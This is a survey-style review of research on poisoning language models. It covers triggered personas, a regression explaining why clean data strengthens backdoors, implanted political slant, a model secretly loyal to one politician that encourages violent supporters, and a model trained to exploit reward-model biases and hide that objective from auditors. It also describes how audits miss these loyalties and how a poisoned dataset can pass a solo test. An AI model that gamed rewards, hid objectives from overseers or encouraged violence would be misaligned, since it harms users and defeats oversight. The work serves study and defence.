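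As a control for training time, Gemma-3-4b was trained on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples for as many steps as the largest mixture. The persona appeared in 7.7 percent of answers, compared with 77.3 percent when 600 examples were poisoned. This shows that long training on mostly clean bird names does not create the persona, but training on 600 archaic names alone for that long might still do so. Runs with a fixed total of 5,000 examples give better evidence because they all took the same number of steps. In those runs, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in at most 4.9 percent of answers when every example was poisoned, and in 39 to 61 percent when 2 to 15 percent of the examples were.

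The persona rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent persona in 55.5 percent of them. Most of the others contained scraps of archaic language, which also appeared only with the trigger name. The link to the trigger is therefore more certain than the strength of the persona.

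In the reward-hacking experiment, the poisoned examples were small, harmless tasks in which the assistant games the stated scoring rule. Each came with an inoculation prompt saying that passing the grading script was the only goal. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. With the inoculation prompt present at test time, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when all the examples were poisoned and 15.7 percent when only a fifth were. In one misaligned answer, the model told a user whose niece might have swallowed a button battery that there was no need to call anyone.

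The untrained model's rate was 4.3 percent, so the increase is modest. Each figure comes from the worst of five checkpoints, which raises it by only about a percentage point. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention grading still produced misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time.

In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch added and were all labeled 7. The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, none of which they had poisoned in training, and the network read 9.8 percent of them as 7. That rate rose to 60.5 percent when they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, but fell to 6.2 percent when they instead added 9,000 clean images of 5,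 6, 8 and 9. The clean data therefore raised the rate only when it showed the digits that had been poisoned.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger name always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Suppose that each is a feature with a size, u for the task and v for the trigger, and that the amount of the trait in an answer is

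y = w_task · u + w_trigger · v

Training sets the two weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make

Σ (y − w_task · u − w_trigger · v)² + λ · (w_task² + w_trigger²)

as small as possible. The sum measures how badly the weights fit the examples. The term with λ penalizes large weights, which stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task feature is much larger than the trigger feature, because the trigger is only a name.

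As a worked case, let the task have size 3, the trigger size 1, and the full trait the value 1. With poison alone, the weights must satisfy

3 · w_task + 1 · w_trigger = 1

Many pairs of weights do. Putting everything on the trigger gives the weights 0 and 1, whose squares add up to 1. The smallest sum of squares comes from weights in the same proportion as the features:

w_task = 3/10 = 0.3 and w_trigger = 1/10 = 0.1

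These weights fit the poisoned examples perfectly, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and their squares add up to only 0.1. But an everyday question with the trigger name doesn't contain the task, so the response is 0.1, probably too weak to produce an answer in German.

Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which adds the condition 3 · w_task = 0. This forces w_task to 0 and w_trigger to 1, so the trigger alone produces the full trait. The poisoned examples are the same as before, but the clean ones rule out any contribution from the task.

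The worked case ignores the number of examples. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, Clarke and colleagues derive the expected share of the trait that the trigger produces by itself:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task. The term a is λ divided by the squared size of the task feature, and c is λ divided by the squared size of the trigger feature. In the worked case, a = λ/9 and c = λ, so c/a = 9. Without clean data and with a small penalty, L = 1/(1 + 0 + 9) = 0.1. With many clean examples of the same task, the last term in the denominator disappears and L rises to 1, as in the worked case. Unrelated clean data leaves L at 0.1.

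The formula also explains why a minimum amount of poison is necessary, because L can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data the developer adds. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared with about 500 poisoned lists but not with 400.

The assumption that training finds the smallest weights is questionable. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that very simple networks minimize the sum of squared weights in one training regime and the sum of absolute weights in another. In the worked case, minimizing the sum of absolute weights would put 1/3 on the task and nothing on the trigger. The trigger alone would then produce no response, but clean examples would still raise that response to 1, so the explanation still holds.

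The formula fits less well in other respects. It predicts that, with a fixed total, the backdoor is strongest when the poisoned share is about √q/(1 + √q). The German peak at 30 percent implies a q of about 0.18, and Gemma's bird-name peak at 8 to 15 percent implies a q of at most 0.03. These values seem too low for clean requests that are nearly identical to the poisoned ones.

The regression also predicts that poison alone never creates a strong backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b learned to answer the trigger name in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. The regression also leaves out the optimizer, yet Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of an Adam-type optimizer. Clarke and colleagues therefore call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

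### Nothing, an unconditional disposition or a conditional one

Clarke and colleagues assume that everyday questions don't resemble the training task at all. If some do, the same weights predict a different outcome. The table extends the worked case to questions that contain the task feature at a third of its size in training.

| Test question | After poison alone | After clean examples of the task |
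|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task, with the trigger | 0.1 | 1 |
| Partly resembles the task, without the trigger | 0.3 | 0 |
| Partly resembles the task, with the trigger | 0.4 | 1 |

A model trained only on poisoned examples seems unaffected when the test questions are unlike the training task, and shows an unconditional disposition when they resemble it. Adding clean examples of the task to the training data makes the disposition conditional in either case.

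The digit classifier shows both effects of poison alone in one network. It read 83.5 percent of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but rarely made this mistake with the digits it had not seen poisoned. Adding clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data removed the error on images without the patch and spread it to the other digits when they had the patch.

Language models can also learn a disposition that needs no trigger when trained only on poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger, and it then gave misaligned answers to general questions 19 to 25 percent of the time, up from 4.8 percent. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered the rate to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent. When they attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 poisoned examples and added the same clean data, the rate was 39 to 44 percent with the tag and at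 most 3.6 percent without it.

Ordinary instructions had no such effect in the German and bird-name experiments. This may be because the bad financial advice already affected answers to ordinary questions, so those answers could serve as the contrast. This resembles the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing insecure code with good conversations, even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

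The outcome therefore depends on what the poisoned examples have in common, which of those features also occur in clean examples, and which appear in the test questions. Quantity also matters, since more clean data weakened the German backdoor when training batches held fewer than one poisoned example on average. The choice of trigger can matter too. One student learned five triggers at once when the names suggested the languages, such as a German name for German, but only the German and French triggers when the names were common American ones.

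A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could thus find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by adding the dataset to the main training data. Suppose a supplier's data recommended company X's printers only to employees of one ministry. The attacker would not have to include ordinary printer advice for everyone else, because the developer's other data would already contain it. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and did not test pretraining, so we don't know whether this would work on a large commercial model.

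### Traces inside the model

The regression also predicts that training on the poison alone will shift a model's activations slightly toward the trait on every prompt, while training on the mixture will shift them strongly, but only when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues tested this in two student models by measuring how far training had moved the activations along the direction in which an instruction to speak German moves them in the original model.

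| Student trained on | Shift toward German, trigger name | Shift toward German, other names |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 100 | 51 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 600 | Small |

The instruction itself produces a shift of 736. The student trained on poison alone had therefore moved toward German for every name, but not enough to change its answers. An auditor who read only those answers would have missed the shift. The measurements come from one student of each kind.

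A model may produce a triggered trait with parts that it already uses for other purposes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, whose developers planted two Latin phrases during pretraining. One phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and the other to German. To find the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that matter most for the switch, the researchers copied each head's activity from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They used a similar test without triggers to identify the heads that represent the output language in normal use.

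Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes, which means three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Switching off the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, as expected. In the two larger models it had no significant effect on French, which they attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

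In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the same group (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found that the reuse is only partial. Early layers combine the words of the trigger into a signal at the trigger's last position. Through most of the middle and late layers, classifiers trained to recognize French in the model's activations classified the text as English. The last layer turns the signal into French output. Disrupting the signal at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout in a form that the classifiers could not recognize. A defender who searched the middle layers for signs of the unwanted behavior would miss this backdoor.

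Both studies concern one harmless behavior in one family of models. They suggest that a trigger can activate abilities a model already has, as the LessWrong commenter argued.

Training on bad examples often gives a model a broad disposition instead of a narrow habit. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that a model can learn to give bad advice only in the trained field, but that the broad solution is more stable and efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fit the training data as well and stayed better aligned on other questions. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. This resembles the extended worked case, in which the model's answer shows the trait to the extent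 that the question shares features with the poison.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in answer length explained most of the apparent cure. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Answer length may be the kind of incidental feature a trait attaches to. Domingues and colleagues say the reason for the broad generalization is still contested.

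### Which feature a printer recommendation would attach to

The regression represents the trait as a single number, y, which could stand for German answers, a persona or loyal service to company X. It can therefore explain which feature a trait attaches to, but not whether the trait is a goal. Clarke and colleagues measured traits only by scoring answers to questions or labels for images, so their experiments included no outcome to devalue.

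The same reasoning suggests what poisoned printer recommendations might teach a model. Every such example both names X and benefits X, so the data cannot separate these two features, just as the poisoned lists could not separate the task from the trigger. The name is probably the larger feature, because it appears in the text while the model must infer the benefit. If the sizes were again 3 and 1, the model would give the name a weight of 0.3 and the benefit a weight of 0.1. After the news that X had sold its printer business, the name alone would still produce a response of 0.9. In a tender that forbids brand names, the benefit alone would produce only 0.1, so the model would fail both tests for a goal. This is a conjecture from a simple model, and a large language model that already knows why companies want recommendations might represent the benefit much more strongly.

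## Implanted favoritism toward a chosen person, company or country

Nobody has run the printer experiment, so the guess that a model would learn company X's name better than what benefits X is untested. But since 2021 researchers have trained models to favor or disparage real people, companies and political camps. The early studies slanted what a model writes about a subject. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger went further and trained a model to have a narrow loyalty to one politician.

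### Slanted text about a chosen name

A summary can be accurate and still flatter its subject. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) used this freedom by training models that did their ordinary job but wrote with a chosen slant whenever the input mentioned a certain name. The check φ in the attack success rate is then another model, such as a sentiment classifier. The attack requires a task with many acceptable answers, because a model that must give the one correct label cannot favor anyone without making a mistake.

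One of their models summarized news articles. When the name appeared in an article, the sentiment classifier rated 65.3 percent of the summaries positive, compared with 41.2 percent for the original model. Without the name, the figure was 40.3 percent. The usual quality score, which measures overlap with summaries written by people, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. On another news collection, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points. A text generator reached 94.4 percent positive, up from 48.3, but the published samples repeat one word of praise over and over, which is close to a fixed payload.

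Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the training procedure and built the classifier's output into the training objective. An attacker who can only supply data could use the slanted model to write examples for someone else's dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that models trained on a dataset containing such examples also become slanted.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, needed only poisoned data from the start. Their attacker picks a topic and an instruction p, the virtual prompt, which never appears in the data. The poisoned model M should answer a question x as follows:

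M(x) = answer to (x + p) if x is about the topic, and answer to x otherwise

They replaced 520 of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Each replacement paired an ordinary question about the topic with an answer that an OpenAI model wrote while following p. The table shows how often answers about the topic were negative when p was an instruction to use a subtly negative tone.

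| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, openly given p | Poisoned Alpaca | OpenAI model, openly given p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Clean Alpaca with the instruction in its prompt resembles the told copy that Schulz and Scheuber propose as a control. It slanted its answers less than the poisoned model did, so training added something that a prompt could not bring out of this small model. The poisoned model slanted its answers almost as often as the model that wrote the poison. This is consistent with the poisoned model having learned to imitate a tone, and doesn't show that it adopted the aim of damaging anyone's reputation.

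The slant needed very little data. With 52 poisoned examples, 40 percent of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26 percent were. The slant also spread little to other topics. After the attack on Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0 to 1.5 percent. The largest change on any comparison topic was for DeepMind, where negative answers rose from 6.2 to 11.5 percent after the attack on OpenAI.

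Clean answers about Biden weakened the attack. When Yan and colleagues added twice as many clean examples about him as poisoned ones, the rate of negative answers fell from 44.5 to 13.0 percent. Clean data strengthened a backdoor in the dilution experiments by Clarke and colleagues, but those clean examples lacked the trigger. In the Biden attack the topic itself was the trigger, so clean examples about him directly taught the model to answer normally on that topic.

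The best defense in the study was to have ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discard the low-rated ones. This worked better against the attack that disparaged Biden than against the one that praised him. Filtering reduced the poisoned share of the data from 1 percent to 0.15 percent in the first attack. In the second, the share after filtering was 1.14 percent, because the filter removed clean and poisoned examples at about the same rate.

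### Opinions that spread from one topic to others

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, asked whether a slant on one political topic changes a model's answers on others. They collected about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers on one topic with one leaning, after removing questions that touched on the other topics. GPT-4 classified the new models' answers, which gave each topic a score:

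S = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), so the largest possible shift is 2. The slant spread widely to other topics. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race leaned strongly right on science, and some of its shifts to the right approached the maximum. In Llama-2, 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved the scores on the economy and on race close to −1, but 100 right-leaning answers on the same subject hardly changed the score on immigration. A slant also spread when the political examples were mixed with about 50 times as many ordinary ones.

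GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the models might have learned phrases that GPT-4 recognizes as partisan. Chen and colleagues checked this with a published political questionnaire and a different judge, and both showed the same trend. Their template for generating answers probably enlarged the effect, because it asks for a response with a distinct political leaning, though it allows a neutral one. The scores may therefore describe which side a model takes when invited to take one, and a user who asks a plain question might see a weaker leaning.

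These results seem to reflect a broad disposition. Opinions on race, science and the economy tend to occur together in the text that models learn from, so examples on one topic can shift the model toward a familiar set of views. An attacker who wanted to help one party might find this useful, but the training data promoted a set of opinions rather than a particular beneficiary.

### A narrow loyalty to one politician

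Lamerton and Roger wanted a model that would help one politician, A, only in particular circumstances. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages the user, even if the act is violent. In all other conversations it behaves like an ordinary assistant. They trained adapters for Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations of several turns each. The conversations fell into three groups:

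- **Positive examples**, in which an extreme user wants to help A and the assistant encourages extreme action.
- **Wrong-activation negatives**, which look similar on the surface but lack the activating circumstances, and in which the assistant refuses.
- **Wrong-principal negatives**, in which an extreme user wants to help a similar politician and the assistant refuses.

Grok-4 wrote new conversations to test the models, whereas DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3 had written the training data. Certain kinds of user, writing styles and ways in which a conversation escalates were also held out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every turn and counted the loyalty as active if any reply showed it. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms.

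| Model | Active when it should be | Inactive when the circumstances are wrong | Inactive when the politician is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, trained without negatives | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Each activation rate comes from 200 conversations, so its margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points. The rates for the three main models are therefore indistinguishable, and a 20-fold increase in size did not make the loyalty activate more often. The held-out conversations differ in style from the training conversations, but in each one the user still describes an extreme plan and asks for support. The list of held-out items also doesn't include politicians, so the models may have been trained to refuse to help some of the eight alternative politicians in the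 test.

### What the model without negatives learned

The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on positive examples is more informative about what this kind of poison teaches. It acted loyal in many conversations where a loyal model should not have. The odds in the table are p/(1 − p), where p is the activation rate, and the last column divides the odds in the trained situation by the odds in each other situation.

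| Conversation | Activation rate | Drop in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme user who wants to help A | 77% | – |
| Extreme user who wants to act against A | 39% | 5-fold |
| Extreme user who wants to help another politician | 19% | 14-fold |
| User without extreme views | 5% | 64-fold |

Every positive example had an extreme user, A's name and a benefit to A, so the model could not tell from the data which of these mattered. It relied mostly on the extreme user, less on the identity of the politician, and least on whether the plan would help A. It encouraged someone who wanted to act against A in 39 percent of cases, working against the person it was supposedly loyal to. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned to respond to extreme content about A, whether or not it benefits A. The regression predicted the same pattern for poisoned printer recommendations, with the benefit as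 the weakest feature.

The loyalty also spread unevenly among other politicians. The model activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative and in none of 11 about another, and it activated most often for politicians in a political cluster similar to A's. It had apparently learned a preference for a type of politician, much as a slant on one topic spread to related opinions in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The groups are small, and the judge was least reliable here. Three of the ten wrong-principal activations that a person checked were false alarms, so the true overall rate may be nearer 13 percent than 19.

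The slant on Biden, by contrast, barely spread to Harris, although the poisoned data included no deliberate counterexamples. The ordinary examples that made up 99 percent of Alpaca's training data may have limited the spread instead, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Training on negative examples removed nearly all of the spread. This makes the main models' high selectivity harder to interpret, because the negative examples showed them directly when to refuse. With enough such examples, a model can learn to tell "supports A" from "opposes A" by the user's tone, without working out what would help A.

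### Diluting the poison

In a real attack, poisoned data would appear alongside ordinary data, so Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned data mixed with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

| Poisoned share of the data | Active when it should be | Inactive when the circumstances are wrong | Inactive when the politician is wrong |
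|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

The differences in activation are within sampling error. However, each model was trained on about 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and only the amount of ordinary data grew. At the lowest poisoned share, that implies about 48,000 / 0.03125 ≈ 1.5 million training examples. The runs show that adding ordinary conversations did not remove the loyalty, but they did not test whether fewer poisoned examples would have been enough. That question matters more to an attacker who can insert only a few.

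### Audits at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then defined five levels of knowledge an auditor might have. At level 1, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2, that these can include secret loyalties. Level 3 adds the circumstances that activate the loyalty. Level 4 adds the politician's name instead of the circumstances, and level 5 gives the auditor everything.

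The first audit used prepared prompts and five techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each model produced 150 responses per level. A response counted as a detection only if a person confirmed that it revealed the specific loyalty.

| Auditor's knowledge | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, no negatives | 32 billion | Untrained models |
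|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: the politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Level 5: everything | 4.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

Knowing the circumstances did not help at all without the name. Knowing the name helped a little, and most of the successes at level 4 came from direct questions or from letting the model play both roles. Asking a model about its loyalty could fail because the model is good at keeping a secret, or because it has only learned to respond to certain conversations and has no secret to tell.

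The second audit used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic in which one model tests another by playing users in various scenarios. It ran 20 conversations per model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3, and Petri's automatic scores for the trained models stayed close to those for untrained ones through level 4. At level 5, where Petri was set up to play desperate supporters of A, human readers found loyal behavior in 40, 50 and 40 percent of conversations with the three main models, in order of size, and in 70 percent with the model trained without negatives.

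The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also behaved in ways that looked loyal in 70 percent of its conversations, more than its trained counterpart. With 20 conversations each, the formula used earlier gives a difference of 30 points plus or minus 29, so the trained model's lower rate is barely distinguishable from chance. Small models often give in to a persistent user, whoever the user supports. In a post about the experiment, Lamerton and Roger suggest that the negative examples made their models more benign than the untrained ones in most audits. An auditor who knew the whole secret and looked for encouragement of extreme supporters would have flagged the untrained model first.

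A more useful check compares A with other politicians. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other names in A's place. Petri's scores for A stood out on three of four measures, and the prepared prompts detected the loyalty in 18 percent of responses for A and 4 to 8 percent for the others. This version of the beneficiary swap helps distinguish loyalty to A from a general tendency to give in, which would appear for every name.

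The cost grows quickly when the auditor doesn't know where to look. A search has to try every plausible politician with every plausible set of circumstances. With 25 principals, the earlier estimate for the high-priority ones, an invented 40 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, it would need

25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 conversations.

Inspecting the training data was far easier. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random examples from each mixture were. Of the examples it rated most concerning, 5 of 7 were poisoned when poison made up 12.5 percent of the data, 3 of 5 at 6.25 percent, and 1 of 3 at 3.125 percent. A human reading these examples would soon have found an assistant supporting political violence, which has no innocent explanation. The model did miss some poison, since 100 random examples at 12.5 percent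 should include about 12 poisoned ones and only five got the top rating. Poison that taught a model to write tenders in company X's favor would contain nothing so blatant, and data that passes on a sentiment without showing it can get through a filter even when the filter's instructions specify exactly what to look for.

### How much poisoned data a loyalty needs

Lamerton and Roger compared the loyalty with a fixed-trigger backdoor, and the result bears on the dispute over whether a model's existing knowledge of the principal lets a loyalty be planted with little training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to the trigger with a one-sentence declaration of love for A. The backdoor hardly worked after 640 examples, but it worked most of the time after 832 and every time after 896. The training run for the loyalty used about 81,000 examples, counting repeats. Lamerton and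 Roger attribute the gap to the loyal behavior being more complex.

The loyalty needed about 90 times as many examples as the backdoor, but the backdoor was much less precise at that point. After about 1,000 examples, its payload also appeared on 21 percent of inputs without the trigger. Reducing this to 1 percent, close to the loyalty's error rate in the wrong circumstances, took 16,000 examples. At similar error rates, the loyalty needed roughly five times as much data.

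The comparison has other weaknesses. Lamerton and Roger do not report how the loyalty grew during training, so a smaller file might have produced the same result. The training also had to overcome Qwen-2.5-Instruct's learned refusal to support violence, while a declaration of love or a printer recommendation meets no such resistance. Some of the extra data may have been needed to break that refusal, not to teach loyalty.

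Other results took far fewer examples. Slanting a model's answers about Biden took 52, moving a model's views on several political topics took 100, and bringing out the Hitler persona in the experiment by Betley and colleagues took 90. All of these give a model a tone, a set of opinions or a character, which pretraining text already contains in abundance. None of them shows that a few examples can give a model an aim that it then pursues by its own means. The result that took 81,000 examples does not show that a few are too few, because the behavior it produced also falls short of a goal.

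Prior knowledge could also make a principal harder to favor or disparage. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI was the easiest topic to slant and abortion the hardest. They suspect that a model's attitude is easier to override when pretraining included less text about the subject, and OpenAI was fairly new at the time. A simpler explanation may be that the poison for abortion was weaker. In their data, the model that wrote it produced negative answers about abortion only 34 percent of the time when told to.

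An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training loyalties to a famous politician and to an invented one, varying the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 50,000. If existing knowledge makes loyalty easier to implant, loyalty to the famous politician should take much less data. The experimenter would have to measure loyalty on tasks that are not in the poisoned data, where the model can help the politician in ways no example showed. Otherwise the experiment would again measure how much data it takes to teach a particular response.

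### Encouragement, not a choice of means

Whether these models act loyally depends on how they judge the user, the plan and the politician, so their activation breadth is greater than that of a model triggered by a fixed phrase. Their action breadth is small. Lamerton and Roger describe the behaviors as defined in advance, not freely chosen by the model to serve the principal. The models write their own sentences and can adapt their advice, but they support a plan that the user brings. They have no tools, and nobody tested whether they would favor A when summarizing a policy report or advising an undecided voter.

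The trained behavior is also a doubtful way to help a politician. Violence by a supporter would often damage A's reputation and chances, so a model with the goal of helping A would have a reason to talk the user out of it. The models encouraged it because their training examples did. To test this with outcome devaluation, an experimenter could write conversations in which an extreme supporter describes a plan that, by the facts in the conversation, would ruin A's career. A model with the goal of helping A should discourage the plan, while a model that only responds to extreme supporters of A should encourage it. The model trained without negative examples activated in 39 percent of conversations directed against A, which suggests that it would encourage the plan. The test would be more informative for the main models, because a user's support for A and a benefit to A coincided in their positive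 examples.

The loyalty was also weaker outside the kind of conversation it came from. The main models activated in about 70 percent of the held-out conversations but in only 40 to 50 percent of those that Petri conducted with full knowledge. The gap was much wider for the three diluted models, which activated in 55 to 65 percent of held-out conversations but in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 under Petri. Lamerton and Roger offer three possible reasons: the models may be too small to generalize, the synthetic data may be too poor, or the negatives may have weakened the behavior as well as limiting its spread. The third reason fits the results for the model without negatives, which activated more often under Petri and was less selective. They also found that the 32-billion-parameter model's behavior was the most clearly tied to A, and they expect a larger model with better data to acquire a more general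 loyalty. Activation rates were equal at all three sizes, which gives that prediction little support so far.

### Toward broader loyalties

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which a model acquired a covert loyalty from its training data and then chose its own ways of serving the principal. The closest recent work, *Loyal Agents* (2026), concerns loyalty that doesn't need to be hidden. It trains agents to protect the interests of the party they represent when someone else could exploit what they disclose. Such an agent must judge whose interests it represents and who may know what, and it can't just refuse to share anything, because it still has to complete its principal's task. All the trained models leaked less information and served the principal better, but the two measures are related, which might explain why both improved.

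The skill that such an agent learns is closer to a goal than encouraging one type of user, because what the agent should disclose depends on how the other side could use the information. But the agent acts for whoever it represents, whereas a planted loyalty would have to favor the same principal no matter who gave the instructions. To test for such a loyalty, an experimenter could have the agent negotiate for a competitor of the suspected principal, and compare its concessions to the principal with its concessions to an unrelated rival.

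## Hidden objectives in audited models

Lamerton and Roger's loyalty models only had to react to a kind of conversation already in their training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave an Anthropic model a more general objective. They left some of the behaviors that follow from this objective out of training to see whether the model would show them anyway.

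In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its scores as the reward. Reward models are biased and score some features higher than people would. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that did whatever it believed reward models score highly, while hiding that it did so.

### How the researchers implanted the objective

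Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama-3.3-70B in three stages.

1. They fine-tuned the model on machine-written documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. For example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, and they mark down health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.
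2. They collected several answers to each of many everyday requests, most of them written under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. Another model then counted how many biases each answer exploited. Using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, they made the high-scoring answers more probable relative to the low-scoring ones.
3. An automated interrogator tried to make the model reveal its objective, and further preference training favored the answers that concealed it.

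In the original experiment, the second stage combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the model was a version of Claude Haiku.

### The held-out biases

For the second stage, the researchers set aside 5 of the 51 biases and discarded every conversation in which one of the five appeared or could have appeared. The model had read that reward models have these five biases, but its preference training was meant to contain no answers that catered to them.

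Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then tested the five held-out biases and five of the 46 trained ones, with 100 requests for each. They chose requests where the bias would be clearly out of place, such as one for a Caesar salad dressing to test the chocolate bias. Preference training made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often, and concealment training did not reverse this.

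The result depended on the training method. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone. They suggest that their filter missed some conversations in which a held-out bias could have appeared but did not. Supervised fine-tuning on those conversations would train the model to leave the bias out.

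A simplified calculation shows why preference training would avoid this. Suppose an answer's probability depends on features f, each with a weight w. For supervised fine-tuning on an answer y, the push on a weight is

f(y) − (average of f over the model's own answers)

If the model exploits a held-out bias in 30 percent of its answers (an invented figure) and the example does not exploit it, the push is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Preference training uses a pair of answers, so the averages cancel and the push is proportional to

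f(preferred answer) − f(rejected answer)

Neither answer exploits the held-out bias, so the push on that bias's weight is 0. The push on a general feature such as "does what reward models like" is 1 − 0 = 1. If the held-out biases share that feature, the model will exploit them more often too.

An attacker who slips finished answers into a supervised dataset is using the method that generalized worse here. In the sabotage experiment described below, however, supervised fine-tuning also spread a behavior to a new kind of task.

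### A goal or a list of biases

The held-out test rules out the explanation that the model learned only 46 separate habits, because those habits would not include the other five. But the model had read about all 51 biases, so it could have learned to do what the documents associate with reward models without caring about the score. The test also covers only five biases, so it shows more about those five than about the objective in general.

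A harder test used biases that did not appear in any of the training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. The preference belonged to a reward model in some versions and to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, in others. The second case is a matched control, because a model seeking high reward-model scores has a reason to use bullet points only in the first. In the Haiku model, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

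The table compares what three explanations predict. The last two tests are not part of the replication.

| Test | 46 separate habits | Doing what the documents describe | Goal of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out biases from the documents | Not exploited | Exploited | Exploited |
| New bias, reported in a news article | Ignored | Probably ignored | Exploited if a reward model has it |
| Article reports that reward models now mark down chocolate | Still adds chocolate | Probably still adds chocolate | Stops adding chocolate |
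| Model learns that nothing will score its answer | Same as before | Same as before | Stops exploiting biases |

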